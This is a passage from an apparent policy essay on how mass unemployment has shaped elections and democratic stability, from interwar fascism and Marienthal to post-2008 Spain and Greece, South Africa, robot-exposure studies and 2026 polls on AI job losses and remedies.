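In Sweden, the Social Democrats won the 1932 election promising public works at normal wages. They had no majority, so in 1933 they struck a deal with the farmers' party, which accepted the works programme in exchange for protecting farm prices. Apart from three months in 1936, they then led every government until 1976. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, whose study comes next, mention Sweden as one of the few countries where the left gained much from the Depression, and attribute this to its activist economic policy. The policy may have contributed more to the votes than to the recovery, since Sweden left the gold standard in 1931 and exports drove much of the recovery.

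### What 171 elections say about Germany

Germany is a single, unusual case. To see how far it generalises, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections held between 1919 and 1939 in 28 countries, mostly European. They tracked votes for anti-system parties, which wanted to replace the system of government itself and were nearly all fascist or communist. On average, these parties' vote share rose from under 4% in a country's last election before the Depression to almost 11% in the later election where they peaked.

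To separate the effect of the economy from that of everything else that went wrong after 1929, they related the fascist vote in each election to earlier growth in national output. They used a Tobit model, which is designed for outcomes that are often zero, because many countries had no fascist vote. The model compares each country with itself at different times, so permanent national differences cannot explain the result. They also controlled for urbanisation, the electoral threshold and the period.

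Growth over the previous three, four or five years had a reliable effect on the fascist vote, but growth over one or two years did not. In countries where fascists won votes, growth 12.65 percentage points lower over three years (one standard deviation) went with a fascist vote share about 1.75 points higher. The communist vote did not respond to growth, perhaps because Moscow had ordered communist parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy.

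The average effect explains only a small part of the extreme right's rise in Germany. Over three years the German economy went from growing by 18% to shrinking by 16%, which accounts for 4.7 points of a rise of about 40. For countries that had not been democracies before 1914, the estimate is 7.8 points. That is a fifth of the German rise, or two-fifths under a broader definition of the extreme right that makes the rise smaller.

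A long democratic history gave the best protection against fascism. In countries that were already democracies before 1914, the link between economic growth and the fascist vote was much weaker, and the fascist share rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929. Fascists gained more in countries that had lost the First World War. Even without Germany, their share rose by more than 8 points in those countries, compared with 2.5 points in the others. Fascists also gained more where parliament was easy to enter. Their share rose by an average of 7.5 points where they already had seats before 1929, compared with 1.3 points where they had none.

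These findings are not equally solid. When Germany is excluded from the data, only democratic history still changes how strongly votes respond to growth. In the main model, the effect of electoral thresholds on votes mostly disappears after controlling for the time period, although higher thresholds clearly reduce extremists' seats. De Bromhead and colleagues also cite a dissenting political scientist, Nancy Bermeo, who argues that economic failure does not consistently predict either the decline of democracy or a loss of public support for it.

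The most important detail for AI is that de Bromhead and colleagues measured output and did not include unemployment in their model. The two moved together in the 1930s. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they mainly emphasized persistence, writing that the effect was greatest where governments let depressed conditions continue. Their data cannot show whether this also holds for unemployment in a growing economy.

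### Marienthal

Austrian socialists disagreed at the time about whether long unemployment would make workers revolutionary or apathetic. According to Marcus's *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested settling the matter by studying Marienthal, a small industrial settlement south of Vienna whose only factory had closed.

A team of young researchers went to the village of Marienthal in the winter of 1931–32. Their book, *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel), first published in German in 1933, is a classic of social science. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) describes their method. Only 80 of about 1,500 inhabitants still had work. The researchers thought people would resent reporters, so every member of the team had to be useful to the village. They handed out clothes, ran a sewing class, offered medical advice and helped in local political groups, while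 taking notes. Migrant Knowledge (2020) lists the material they gathered, including records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families.

*Marienthal*, a study of an Austrian village after its factory closed, found very little revolt. Families lived on about a quarter of their former wages. Borrowing from the village library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60%, although the unemployed could have it for a nominal price. The party's lighter, more expensive paper lost only 27%. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the German nationalist athletics club lost half. The cremation society, which spared families the cost of a funeral, grew by 19%.

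Political conflict gave way to spite between neighbours. Anonymous letters to the authorities accusing someone of working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, but the number that turned out to be true rose only from 6 to 7.

Jahoda and colleagues classed 70% of families as resigned, meaning they kept the house in order and cared for the children but had no plans or hopes. Another 23% were unbroken, and 7% had broken down in despair or neglect. In a smaller group, Lazarsfeld found that unbroken families had 34 schillings a month, resigned ones 30 and broken ones 23. Relief shrank the longer a person was out of work, so he expected more families to break down.

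The village's voting hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 79% in 1932, and turnout was 92% both times. The high turnout doesn't show that villagers were politically engaged, because Austrian law required them to vote.

The Marienthal study covered a single, strongly socialist village. Sixty people, mostly young, had already emigrated, including some of the most energetic. Lazarsfeld wrote decades later that the sampling had probably never been very good. He also suggested that the early Nazi movement in Germany did well partly because it put unemployed men in barracks and kept them busy. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that the study gave Austrian Marxists grounds for calling the jobless unreliable, as likely to turn reactionary as revolutionary.

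The resignation of Austria's unemployed did not protect its democracy. The chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down parliament in March 1933, and his forces crushed the Social Democrats in a few days of fighting in February 1934. The party was plausibly easier to beat because it had lost a third of its members in places like Marienthal. Resignation that keeps people from revolting may also keep them from defending an elected parliament.

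### Britain in the 1980s

British unemployment was a little over 5% when Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won office in 1979. By 1982 more than three million people were claiming unemployment benefit. The rate peaked at 11.9% in 1984 and stayed above 10% until 1987. Average unemployment was higher in 1980–85 (10.9%) than in 1930–38 (9.8%), according to Eichengreen and Hatton, although another estimate they cite puts the 1930–38 average at 11.7%.

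The Conservatives won the 1983 election with a majority of 144 seats while unemployment was still rising, and won again in 1987 with a majority of about 100. Their share of the vote was 42% both times, down less than two points from 1979. They were lucky that Britain had won the Falklands War in 1982 and that the opposition vote split almost evenly between Labour and an alliance of Liberals and former Labour politicians. But the nearly 90% of the workforce who had jobs also had reason to support the government, because inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983 and real pay rose.

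The joblessness was concentrated in mining and manufacturing areas in northern England, Scotland and Wales, where many seats were safely Labour anyway. Riots in several cities in 1981 and a year-long miners' strike in 1984–85 did not force the government to change course. It ended the earnings-related part of unemployment benefit, set up training schemes for school-leavers, and let the number of people on long-term sickness benefit roughly double, which kept many older workers out of the unemployment count. This is the best example of policy tolerance in a rich democracy. It is also the rich-country case that looks most like AI unemployment, because the economy was growing from 1981 onwards.

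### Spain and Greece

The crisis after 2008 was a much harsher test. Spanish unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, and it was still above 11% in 2024. Greek unemployment reached 27.5%, and output fell by about a quarter. In both countries, more than half of the labour force under 25 was unemployed.

Voters in Spain and Greece punished whoever was in power. Spain's Socialists fell from 44% of the vote in 2008 to 29% in 2011. The conservative People's Party replaced them and lost its majority in 2015, although it stayed in office until 2018. In Greece, the centre-left party PASOK fell from 44% in 2009 to 13% in May 2012 and under 5% in January 2015.

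Electing a new government did little to change Greece's budget cuts. The country depended on loans from the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded the cuts. In January 2015 Greeks elected Syriza, a radical left party that had promised to end them. In July, 61% voted in a referendum to reject the lenders' terms. Within days the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, accepted terms at least as strict, and in September he won re-election. It is hard to tell whether voters had accepted the policy or had concluded that they had no say in it.

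Democracy survived in both countries, though Spain had held free elections only since 1977 and Greece since 1974. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn entered the Greek parliament in 2012 with 7% of the vote, but it lost all its seats in 2019. In 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. Both countries belonged to the European Union, which admits only democracies.

State support was patchy. From 2012, Greek workers who lost their jobs got a flat €360 a month for at most a year, and the country had no nationwide minimum income scheme until 2017. Spanish insurance was more generous, but people out of work for more than two years got small allowances or nothing. By 2013 about three million people in Spain and nearly 900,000 in Greece had been out of work for more than a year.

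### South Africa

No other established democracy has lived with unemployment like South Africa's. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.5 million people were unemployed and 16.7 million were employed, an official unemployment rate of 33.6% (IT-Online, 2026). Including another 3.7 million who wanted to work but had given up looking raises the rate to about 42%. The official rate has not been below 20% this century, even between 2005 and 2007, when the economy was growing by more than 5% a year.

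The African National Congress (ANC), which led the struggle against apartheid, won every national election from 1994 to 2019 with at least 57% of the vote. In 2024 it dropped to 40%, accepted the result and formed a coalition. It had kept its majority for thirty years despite unemployment that would have brought down most European governments within one term. Voters had good reasons to stay loyal. The ANC had ended white minority rule, and apartheid was partly to blame for the high unemployment because it gave black South Africans poor schooling and forced many of them to live far from jobs. The party also greatly expanded cash grants, and about 19 million people now receive a permanent one, mostly for children or the elderly.

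Most of those grants do not go to the jobless. Working-age adults without a disability get almost nothing unless they have recently held a formal job. The main exception is a monthly payment of 350 rand for adults with no income, which was introduced in the pandemic and which the government has repeatedly extended.

Loyalty to the ANC has weakened. Turnout among registered voters fell from 89% in 1999 to 59% in 2024, which looks rather like the withdrawal from politics in Marienthal, but on a national scale. Anger has also led to violence. More than 350 people died in July 2021 in riots and looting that began after former president Jacob Zuma was jailed. Zuma's new party won almost 15% of the vote in 2024, so unemployment was not the only reason the ANC lost support.

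### A fast shock with fast support

The pandemic put more people out of work more quickly than any of these crises. US unemployment was 3.5% in February 2020 and 14.8% in April, and employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months. On 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency, President Trump signed a law that sent most adults $1,200, extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed, and added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit until the end of July. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76% of those eligible for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned. Poverty, counting government support as income, fell from almost 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020.

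Most European governments paid employers to keep staff on. Britain's scheme covered 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month, supported 8.9 million jobs at its peak, and kept unemployment to a little over 5%.

It is difficult to find an effect of pandemic unemployment on elections. Trump lost narrowly in November 2020 and tried to overturn the result, for reasons that had little to do with unemployment. New Zealand's Labour government won by a landslide the month before. The pandemic did show that a rich state can replace the income of millions of people within weeks if politicians want it to.

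Americans supported generous aid for the unemployed during the pandemic for unusual reasons. Governments had ordered businesses to close, few people blamed the jobless, and most people expected the work to come back. In April 2020, 78% of unemployed Americans said their layoff was temporary. The generous aid also ended quickly. Congress let the $600 weekly supplement lapse when unemployment was still 10.2%, later agreed to $300, and ended the special benefits in September 2021. About half the states had cut them off before that, as employers complained that they could not find staff, the kind of opposition Kalecki had predicted. People who permanently lost their jobs to AI would need support with no end date, and the pandemic is a poor guide to how voters would respond to that.

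### What softened the politics

The democracies that survived mass unemployment had some things in common that kept joblessness from leading to hunger or revolt. The most basic is that even at 26% unemployment, about three workers in four have a job, and most of the rest live with someone who has an income. In Spain, at the worst point in 2013, about one household in ten had every active member out of work. Unemployment spread evenly through families causes less hardship than it would if a quarter of families had no income.

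Pensions supported many of the unemployed. In Greek surveys from the mid-2010s, about half of households named a pension as their main source of income, despite repeated pension cuts. Many unemployed young people in Spain and Greece stayed with their parents. In South Africa, the economists Stephan Klasen and Ingrid Woolard found that jobless people also often remain in, or move to, households that receive a pension or a wage. This keeps them fed, but households with a pension are often in the countryside, far from any work, so living there also prolongs their unemployment.

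Informal, undeclared work helped southern Europe live with mass unemployment, because many people counted as unemployed were earning something. How much it helped is guesswork. It explains less of how South Africa has coped, because the informal sector there provides under a fifth of jobs, an unusually low share for a country at its income level.

Unemployment also fell more heavily on people with less political influence. In 2013 the unemployment rate was over 36% in Andalusia and under 17% in the Basque Country. Young people in Spain and Greece were more than twice as likely to be unemployed as the workforce as a whole, and they vote less than older people. Spanish firms cut temporary staff first, much as insider-outsider theory would predict. More than 400,000 people emigrated from Greece between 2008 and 2013, which reduced both the unemployment rate and the number of angry young voters.

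None of this means people were content. These cushions gave governments and democracy more time, and much more in South Africa and Greece, but they did not bring the jobs back.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Apart from South Africa and 1980s Britain, all of these episodes were slumps. Output and tax revenue fell, and governments believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could not afford to help. If AI caused unemployment by doing the work itself, output would probably be rising. A government could then pay for support that Brüning in Germany or Tsipras in Greece could not, and no lender or gold standard would force it to make cuts.

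Economic growth ought to make AI unemployment easier to live with, and the interwar link between shrinking output and fascist votes gives some support to this. But growth could also make people angrier. In a slump nearly everyone loses something, and a government can blame the world economy. It is harder to explain to someone who has been jobless for five years why a richer country has nothing for them. Britain in the 1980s is evidence that a government can stay in power with 12% unemployment when most voters are doing well. These cases include no comparable evidence for 25%, because South Africa's voters had a loyalty to their government that no party in a rich country can count on.

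The people affected might be different too. Marienthal's jobless were textile workers, and Britain's were disproportionately miners and factory workers in places the government did not need to win. AI might hit graduates in capital cities, who vote more, write more and know how to organise. In Spain, for example, young people, many of them graduates, filled the squares of Madrid and Barcelona in May 2011. In January 2014 a group of university lecturers helped to found a new party, Podemos, which won 21% of the vote less than two years later. It never won an election but entered government in 2020. But graduates are more likely to have savings and parents who can support them, which would help to limit unrest for a while.

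Emigration and family support would not cushion unemployment from AI as well. Greek engineers could move to Germany, but if AI were doing engineers' work everywhere, they would have nowhere better to go. Parents can support a jobless child for a few years if they have jobs or pensions, but pensions depend on workers' contributions or other taxes.

The assumption that growth will pay for support may also be wrong for many countries. If the profits from AI go mainly to companies in the United States and China, a country that buys their services could lose jobs and the income tax from them without gaining much else to tax. Its position would be closer to Greece's in 2012 than to Britain's in 1984.

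## How unemployment and automation have changed votes

Eight cases are too few to show how much of a political upheaval came from unemployment and how much from a lost war, foreign lenders or an unpopular leader. Social scientists who study recent elections get more cases by comparing hundreds of regions in Europe and the United States to estimate how far votes move when jobs disappear. Nearly all of their estimates are based on job losses from the 2008 financial crisis, foreign competition or industrial robots, because AI has eliminated few jobs so far.

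### Separating cause from coincidence

Comparing regions in a single election is misleading, because a region with high unemployment may also have been poor, rural and hostile to the capital for a century. Researchers therefore compare each region with its own past, as the study of interwar elections did with countries. Suppose unemployment rises by 8 points in one region and 2 points in another, while the vote for anti-establishment parties rises by 10 points in the first and 4 in the second. Unemployment rose by 6 points more in the first region, and so did the anti-establishment vote. Comparing the increases also removes the effect of anything that changed the vote equally in both regions.

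Something else could still have changed in the same places at the same time, so researchers use the industries a region had before the shock to predict how badly the shock would hit it. Construction collapsed in much of Europe after 2008, so a region with many builders in 2005 was likely to lose jobs whatever its politics. Researchers then test whether votes changed with the part of the rise in unemployment that the old industry mix, which economists call an instrument, predicts. The method gives the right answer only if the old industry mix affects later votes solely through unemployment, which no statistical test can prove.

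### The 2008 crisis in Europe

*The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017), the main study of this kind, matched unemployment to election results in about 225 regions of 26 countries between 2000 and 2017. The average vote share of the parties it classes as anti-establishment (far-right, radical-left, populist, Eurosceptic and separatist) rose from 25% before the crisis to 32% after it.

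Each one-point rise in a region's unemployment rate was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in these parties' vote share, and the figure for populist parties alone was almost the same. In southern Europe, much of the protest vote went to new radical-left parties such as Podemos and Syriza. In the formerly communist countries, the radical left lost votes where unemployment rose, and voters leaned towards nationalists. The link between unemployment and protest voting was weak in a central group of countries that includes Germany, France and Austria.

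The instrument for unemployment is construction's share of the regional economy before the crisis. Where that share was one percentage point higher, unemployment later rose by about 1.25 points more and the anti-establishment vote by about 1.6 points more. Dividing 1.6 by 1.25 gives roughly 1.3 points of the vote per point of unemployment. Other versions of the calculation, which allow for different trends in different parts of Europe or use every election separately, give between 2 and 4.4 points.

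The larger estimates could be closer to the truth, because random errors in official unemployment figures pull simple estimates towards zero. But a building bust also destroys savings and leaves families with mortgages they cannot pay, which could change votes among people who kept their jobs. Algan and colleagues found no sign that corruption, education or migration explained the result.

Their analysis of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union gives reason to be wary of the construction instrument. In the simple comparison, Leave's vote share was about 4 to 5.5 points higher for each extra point that unemployment had risen in a district. With the instrument, the estimate is 12 to 17 points. Unemployment had risen by about 2 points in the average district, so the higher estimates would attribute 24 to 35 of Leave's 52 points to that rise, which is hard to believe. More likely,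 places with a large construction industry would have voted Leave anyway.

In both the European and British data, the rise in unemployment predicted votes better than its level did. This matches American models of presidential approval, in which voters react when conditions worsen and then partly get used to them.

### From a six-point rise to 20% unemployment

In a region where anti-establishment parties have 25% of the vote, a 6-point rise in unemployment would increase their share to about 31%, by the simple estimate. The table applies the study's different estimates to that rise and to a 16-point rise, which would take US unemployment from 4% to 20%.

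| Estimate by Algan and colleagues | Vote points per point of unemployment | 6-point rise | 16-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions over time, leaving out the hardest-hit quarter | about 0.5, not statistically significant | 3 | 8 |
| Regions over time, all regions | about 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Before and after the crisis, construction instrument | 1.3 to 2.4 | 8 to 14 | 20 to 38 |
| Regions over time, construction instrument | 2.1 to 4.4 | 12 to 26 | 33 to 70 |

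The last column is not a forecast, since at its top end anti-establishment parties would win 95% of the vote. In the first two rows, small rises in unemployment moved votes much less per percentage point than large ones did, so extrapolating from small shocks would understate the effect of a large one. Extrapolating from large shocks means relying on southern Europe. Only eight regions had unemployment above 30% in 2013, six in Spain and two in Greece, and both countries were cutting public spending hard at the time.

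Comparisons between regions also cannot measure the effect of a shock that hits a whole country at once. If unemployment rose by 10 points in every region, there would be no differences to compare, and the method would show no effect however angry voters became. AI could hit most regions together, and national news, leaders and the parties on offer would then matter more than differences between regions. For example, unemployed Spaniards could not vote for Podemos until it was founded in 2014.

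### Trust in institutions and trust in people

Algan and colleagues also used the European Social Survey, which interviews around 2,000 people per country every two years. After allowing for different trends across Europe, a 5-percentage-point rise in regional unemployment lowered trust in the national parliament by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Satisfaction with how democracy was working fell by nearly 3 points. In southern Europe as a whole, satisfaction dropped from 55 to 40 after the crisis.

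Trust in other people, the police and the United Nations hardly changed. People seem to have blamed politicians and European institutions without becoming suspicious of everyone. Someone can also be dissatisfied with how democracy works without wanting to abolish it. The same respondents were unhappy with the government and the economy, and a new government or a recovery could change that.

Two findings matter for AI. Graduates lost trust in parliament almost as much as people who had not been to college, and people over 60 lost more trust than people under 30, although the young had lost more jobs. Youth unemployment can apparently change the politics of parents and grandparents, who vote more than the young.

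### Robots

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than a banking crisis, because firms install them to do people's work while output keeps growing. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. No one counts robots by county, so they estimated each area's exposure from national figures. They took the increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry between 2011 and 2015, then averaged these increases, weighting each industry by its share of local workers.

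If the number of robots per thousand workers rose by 15 in car-making and by 0.2 everywhere else, an area with 2% of its workers in car-making would have an exposure of about 0.5 (0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.2). An area with 10% in car-making would have an exposure of about 1.7. The economists then related exposure to the change between 2012 and 2016 in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties.

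Frey and colleagues found that each extra unit of exposure to robots went with 2 more points for Trump before any adjustments, and about 0.5 more after they adjusted for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and state. By the adjusted estimate, a county more exposed than three-quarters of the others would have swung towards Trump by only about 0.4 points more than one less exposed than three-quarters of them, compared with an average swing of 5.9 points. The link remained positive when they predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980, and when they used robot adoption in Europe in place of American figures.

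They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen. By the smallest estimate, average exposure added about 0.45 percentage points to Trump's vote share and so 0.9 points to his lead. He won each of the three states by less than 0.8 points, so almost anything else that moved half a point of the vote would also have been decisive.

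Western Europe shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, combined district results and individual voting data from 14 countries between 1993 and 2016, and predicted each country's robot adoption from that of other countries. Greater exposure to robots raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties. It also made people rate their economic situation as worse, feel less satisfied with democracy, and feel less able to influence politics.

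A person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a warehouse. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the same three researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before automation. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People who were more vulnerable by this measure were again more likely to support the radical right.

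Technology also creates satisfied voters. Gallego and Kurer (2022) conclude in their research review, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, that routine workers have been the main losers from recent technology and disproportionately support populist parties, while a large group of winners supports the status quo. Using British panel data, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll found in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* that as industries went digital, workers with at least a middling education benefited, voted more and became more likely to back the governing party. A government can survive automation for a long time if the winners outnumber the losers. At 20% unemployment there might still be enough winners, provided they felt safe.

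### AI and the 2024 American election

There is little evidence on how AI itself has changed votes, and one of the first studies of actual votes points in the opposite direction from the robot studies. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It uses millions of job advertisements to measure the share of each county's demand for workers that came from AI jobs, and treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the shock.

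Counties with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in this measure, only about 0.1% of vacancies, gave the Democrats 3.4 points more of the vote. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning counties and 2 in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues suggest that AI hiring improved the local economy, which led moderate voters to reward the party holding the presidency, and that it also attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

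The finding is from places where AI created jobs, so it is weak evidence of how voters would react to losing them. One vacancy in a thousand also seems too few to change more than three votes in a hundred. Counties that advertise AI jobs tend to have universities and technology firms, and the Democratic vote may have held up better there for other reasons in a year when the party's national share fell by about 3 points. Antoniades and colleagues test several such explanations, including the pandemic, imports and robots, and their result holds.

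The Democrats were both the party of the left and the party in power in 2024, so that election cannot show whether voters were favoring the left or rewarding the government. If they were rewarding the government, the same hiring would help a Republican president, and AI job losses would hurt whoever was in office. The study also cites work by Inglese suggesting that young people's views may move left in response to AI, if they move at all. That would differ from the reaction of Europe's factory workers. Young people are also the group whose employment is shrinking in the payroll data.

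### Anger or abstention

People who lose work may stop voting. In the European regions, a 6-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 2- to 3-point fall in turnout, though Algan and colleagues found no effect on turnout when they used the construction instrument. González-Rostani, a political scientist who studies automation, argues that economic uncertainty can stop people from believing that they matter in politics. This resembles the resignation that researchers found in Marienthal, except that most modern voters can choose not to vote.

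A government loses less when a supporter stays at home than when that supporter switches to its main rival, because abstention cuts its lead over that rival by one vote and switching cuts it by two. If most unemployed people withdrew from politics, unemployment could stay high without much electoral pressure to reduce it.

Rising unemployment also changes the votes of people who are not jobless, and simple arithmetic suggests they are the majority of those who react. About 60% of adults are in the labour force, so a 6-point rise in unemployment means fewer than 4 more jobless people per 100 adults. If two-thirds of adults vote, a 6-point gain for populists is 4 voters per 100 adults. Even if every newly unemployed person switched to a populist party, that would not quite produce the gain, and some of them do not vote. More people pass through unemployment than the rate shows at any one time,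 but many of the new populist voters must still have had jobs.

Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* also cites several studies that link automation to populist voting through fear of losing social status. One of them, by Thomas Kurer in 2020, followed workers over time and found that a sense of relative decline drew people to the populist right more than actual poverty did. The estimates of who voted for the Nazis in the early 1930s are consistent with this finding.

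### Economics or culture

Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2016 that populism is mainly a cultural backlash, in which older and more traditional voters reject the liberal values that have spread since the 1960s. Unemployment and protest votes are only weakly linked in the richer centre of Europe, which supports their argument. The radical right was strong in Austria and Switzerland even when jobs were plentiful.

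Algan and colleagues reply that the crisis itself produced much of the distrust of politicians that Inglehart and Norris treat as a cultural cause of populism. They also found that rising unemployment made people more likely to think immigrants were bad for the economy, but no more likely to think they were bad for the country's cultural life. Average attitudes to immigrants became slightly warmer while populists were making their largest gains, so growing hostility cannot easily explain the timing of those gains.

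The economic and cultural explanations are compatible. Anelli and colleagues (2021) found that vulnerability to robots still predicted radical-right support after they controlled for nativism, traditional values and fear of losing status, and that it interacted with these factors. People may start looking for a protest party when jobs are lost, and their culture may largely determine which one they find acceptable.

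### Why voters rarely blame machines

Few people who have lost jobs to automation have voted for parties that promise to restrict it. Antoniades and colleagues cite research finding that workers mostly blame trade and immigration for their insecurity. They also note that Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment, won little support. Gallego and Kurer warn that voters who misjudge the cause of economic change may back policies that do not address it.

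Not everyone makes this mistake. Frey and colleagues report a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, in which 35% said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they were not working, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. But in 2016 one candidate was offering to stop imports and immigrants, and no equally prominent candidate was offering to stop robots. Parties are now changing their positions on AI, and voters could start to blame AI companies if prominent politicians do. The decline of labour unions may also have affected votes. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig, one of the researchers behind the European robot studies, suggests that this decline is part of the reason economic distress turned people to the right, though he was still collecting the data to test this.

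### Whether compensation softens the reaction

The best evidence that support for the jobless matters to voters comes from Britain, where the government cut a wide range of benefits from 2010. The losses ranged from about £177 a year per working-age adult in the City of London to £914 in the seaside town of Blackpool. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, gained more after 2010 where the cuts were deeper. The extra gain was between 3 and 12 percentage points, depending on the type of election.

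Places with deep cuts also had many claimants, so they might simply have been poor areas that were already drifting towards UKIP. Fetzer therefore also followed individuals in a long-running survey. People who lost money through particular reforms, such as a cut in housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom, moved towards UKIP compared with similar people who had not lost money. He concluded that Remain could have won without the cuts. His results are strong evidence that cutting support loses votes, and they fit the finding that spending cuts helped the Nazis. They are weaker evidence that adding support wins votes, because people may resent a loss more than they appreciate a gain.

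A more direct test comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for workers displaced by imports. Yotam Margalit's 2011 study of the 2004 presidential election found that George W. Bush lost more votes from layoffs caused by foreign competition than from other layoffs, but lost fewer where more of the affected workers had qualified for the aid. However, workers with an active union or a helpful state government were more likely to get the aid, and such places may have voted differently anyway.

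Trust in the European Parliament held up better in European countries where social benefits per person grew more during the crisis. Algan and colleagues present this as a country-level correlation, which could arise largely because richer countries suffered less.

Sweden's welfare state, one of the more generous in the world, replaced part of the income that laid-off workers lost but did not prevent a protest vote. Sirus Dehdari found that layoff notices to low-skilled Swedish-born workers accounted for nearly a third of the radical-right Sweden Democrats' gains, and that the effect was larger where more low-skilled immigrants lived. The protest vote might have been larger without the benefits.

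Governments may find it easier to fund help for workers hurt by automation than for those hurt by trade. Italo Colantone, who worked with Stanig on the robot studies, told Bocconi University that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots succeed and produce wealth that governments could redistribute. But payments to the jobless do not reach people who have work and fear losing it, who are probably a large part of the protest vote. Winning them over might take job security or a benefit that also goes to people in work.

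## What people say they want when machines take jobs

Election results can show that places which lost jobs turned against the government, but not which remedy their voters wanted. Pollsters can ask people directly, and in 2026 they asked Americans about AI and jobs almost every month. The answers about how AI will affect employment are fairly consistent, but those about what governments should do vary widely depending on the wording, the alternatives offered and who would pay.

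### Expecting growth without jobs

Most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more (McClain and Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that 79% expected job losses within ten years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about 70% expected fewer jobs, as did 63% in a February YouGov survey (2026).

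Americans also tend to think the economy will grow. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults that CivicScience ran for Axios in October. People who thought AI would speed up growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points, but pessimists about job creation outnumbered optimists by 30 points. On balance, Americans expect rising output with fewer jobs, a combination that most of the historical cases lacked.

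Far fewer people worry about their own jobs, and the number depends on whether the question also covers their family's jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A YouGov poll in May 2026 asked about jobs that people or their families rely on. Among those with family incomes under $50,000, 56% were somewhat or very worried, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. If workers want insurance mainly against their own risk, the 27% figure is the most relevant, and it is still a minority.

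Just mentioning AI in a survey question seems to make people more worried. In a March survey of 6,594 Americans, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI. Only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family in that time for any reason, which includes AI. Blue Rose also found that 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 41% were pessimistic and 44% optimistic about its "future development".

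### Jobs or money

*People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries by two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project. Asked which world they would prefer to live in, 52% chose one with guaranteed jobs and 39% chose one with guaranteed income. The survey averaged about 17 people per country, too few to estimate preferences in any one country.

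A Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans found the same preference when it asked them to imagine a more extreme scenario, in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, describes the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Respondents preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no duty to work. Fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests, even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea most. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards a UBI, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the job guarantee.

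Blue Rose found a much bigger gap in its March survey, when it asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses. Creating jobs beat giving people money by 54% to 17%, and 15% wanted the government to stay out of it. But Blue Rose, which works for Democrats, offered a choice between "good-paying jobs" and money to "meet their basic needs", which tilts answers towards jobs.

Other pollsters found much more support for cash. In *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight let 1,000 adults choose as many as they liked from a list of seven ideas. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters in July 2026 about taxing AI companies to pay for various programmes. SciPol's *Americans split on universal basic income for workers displaced by AI* reports a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University.

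| What people were choosing | Poll | Share favouring cash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct income support, or good-paying jobs, or neither | Blue Rose Research, 6,594 Americans | 17% |
| Guaranteed income or guaranteed jobs | Perrigo, over 1,000 people in 60 countries | 39% |
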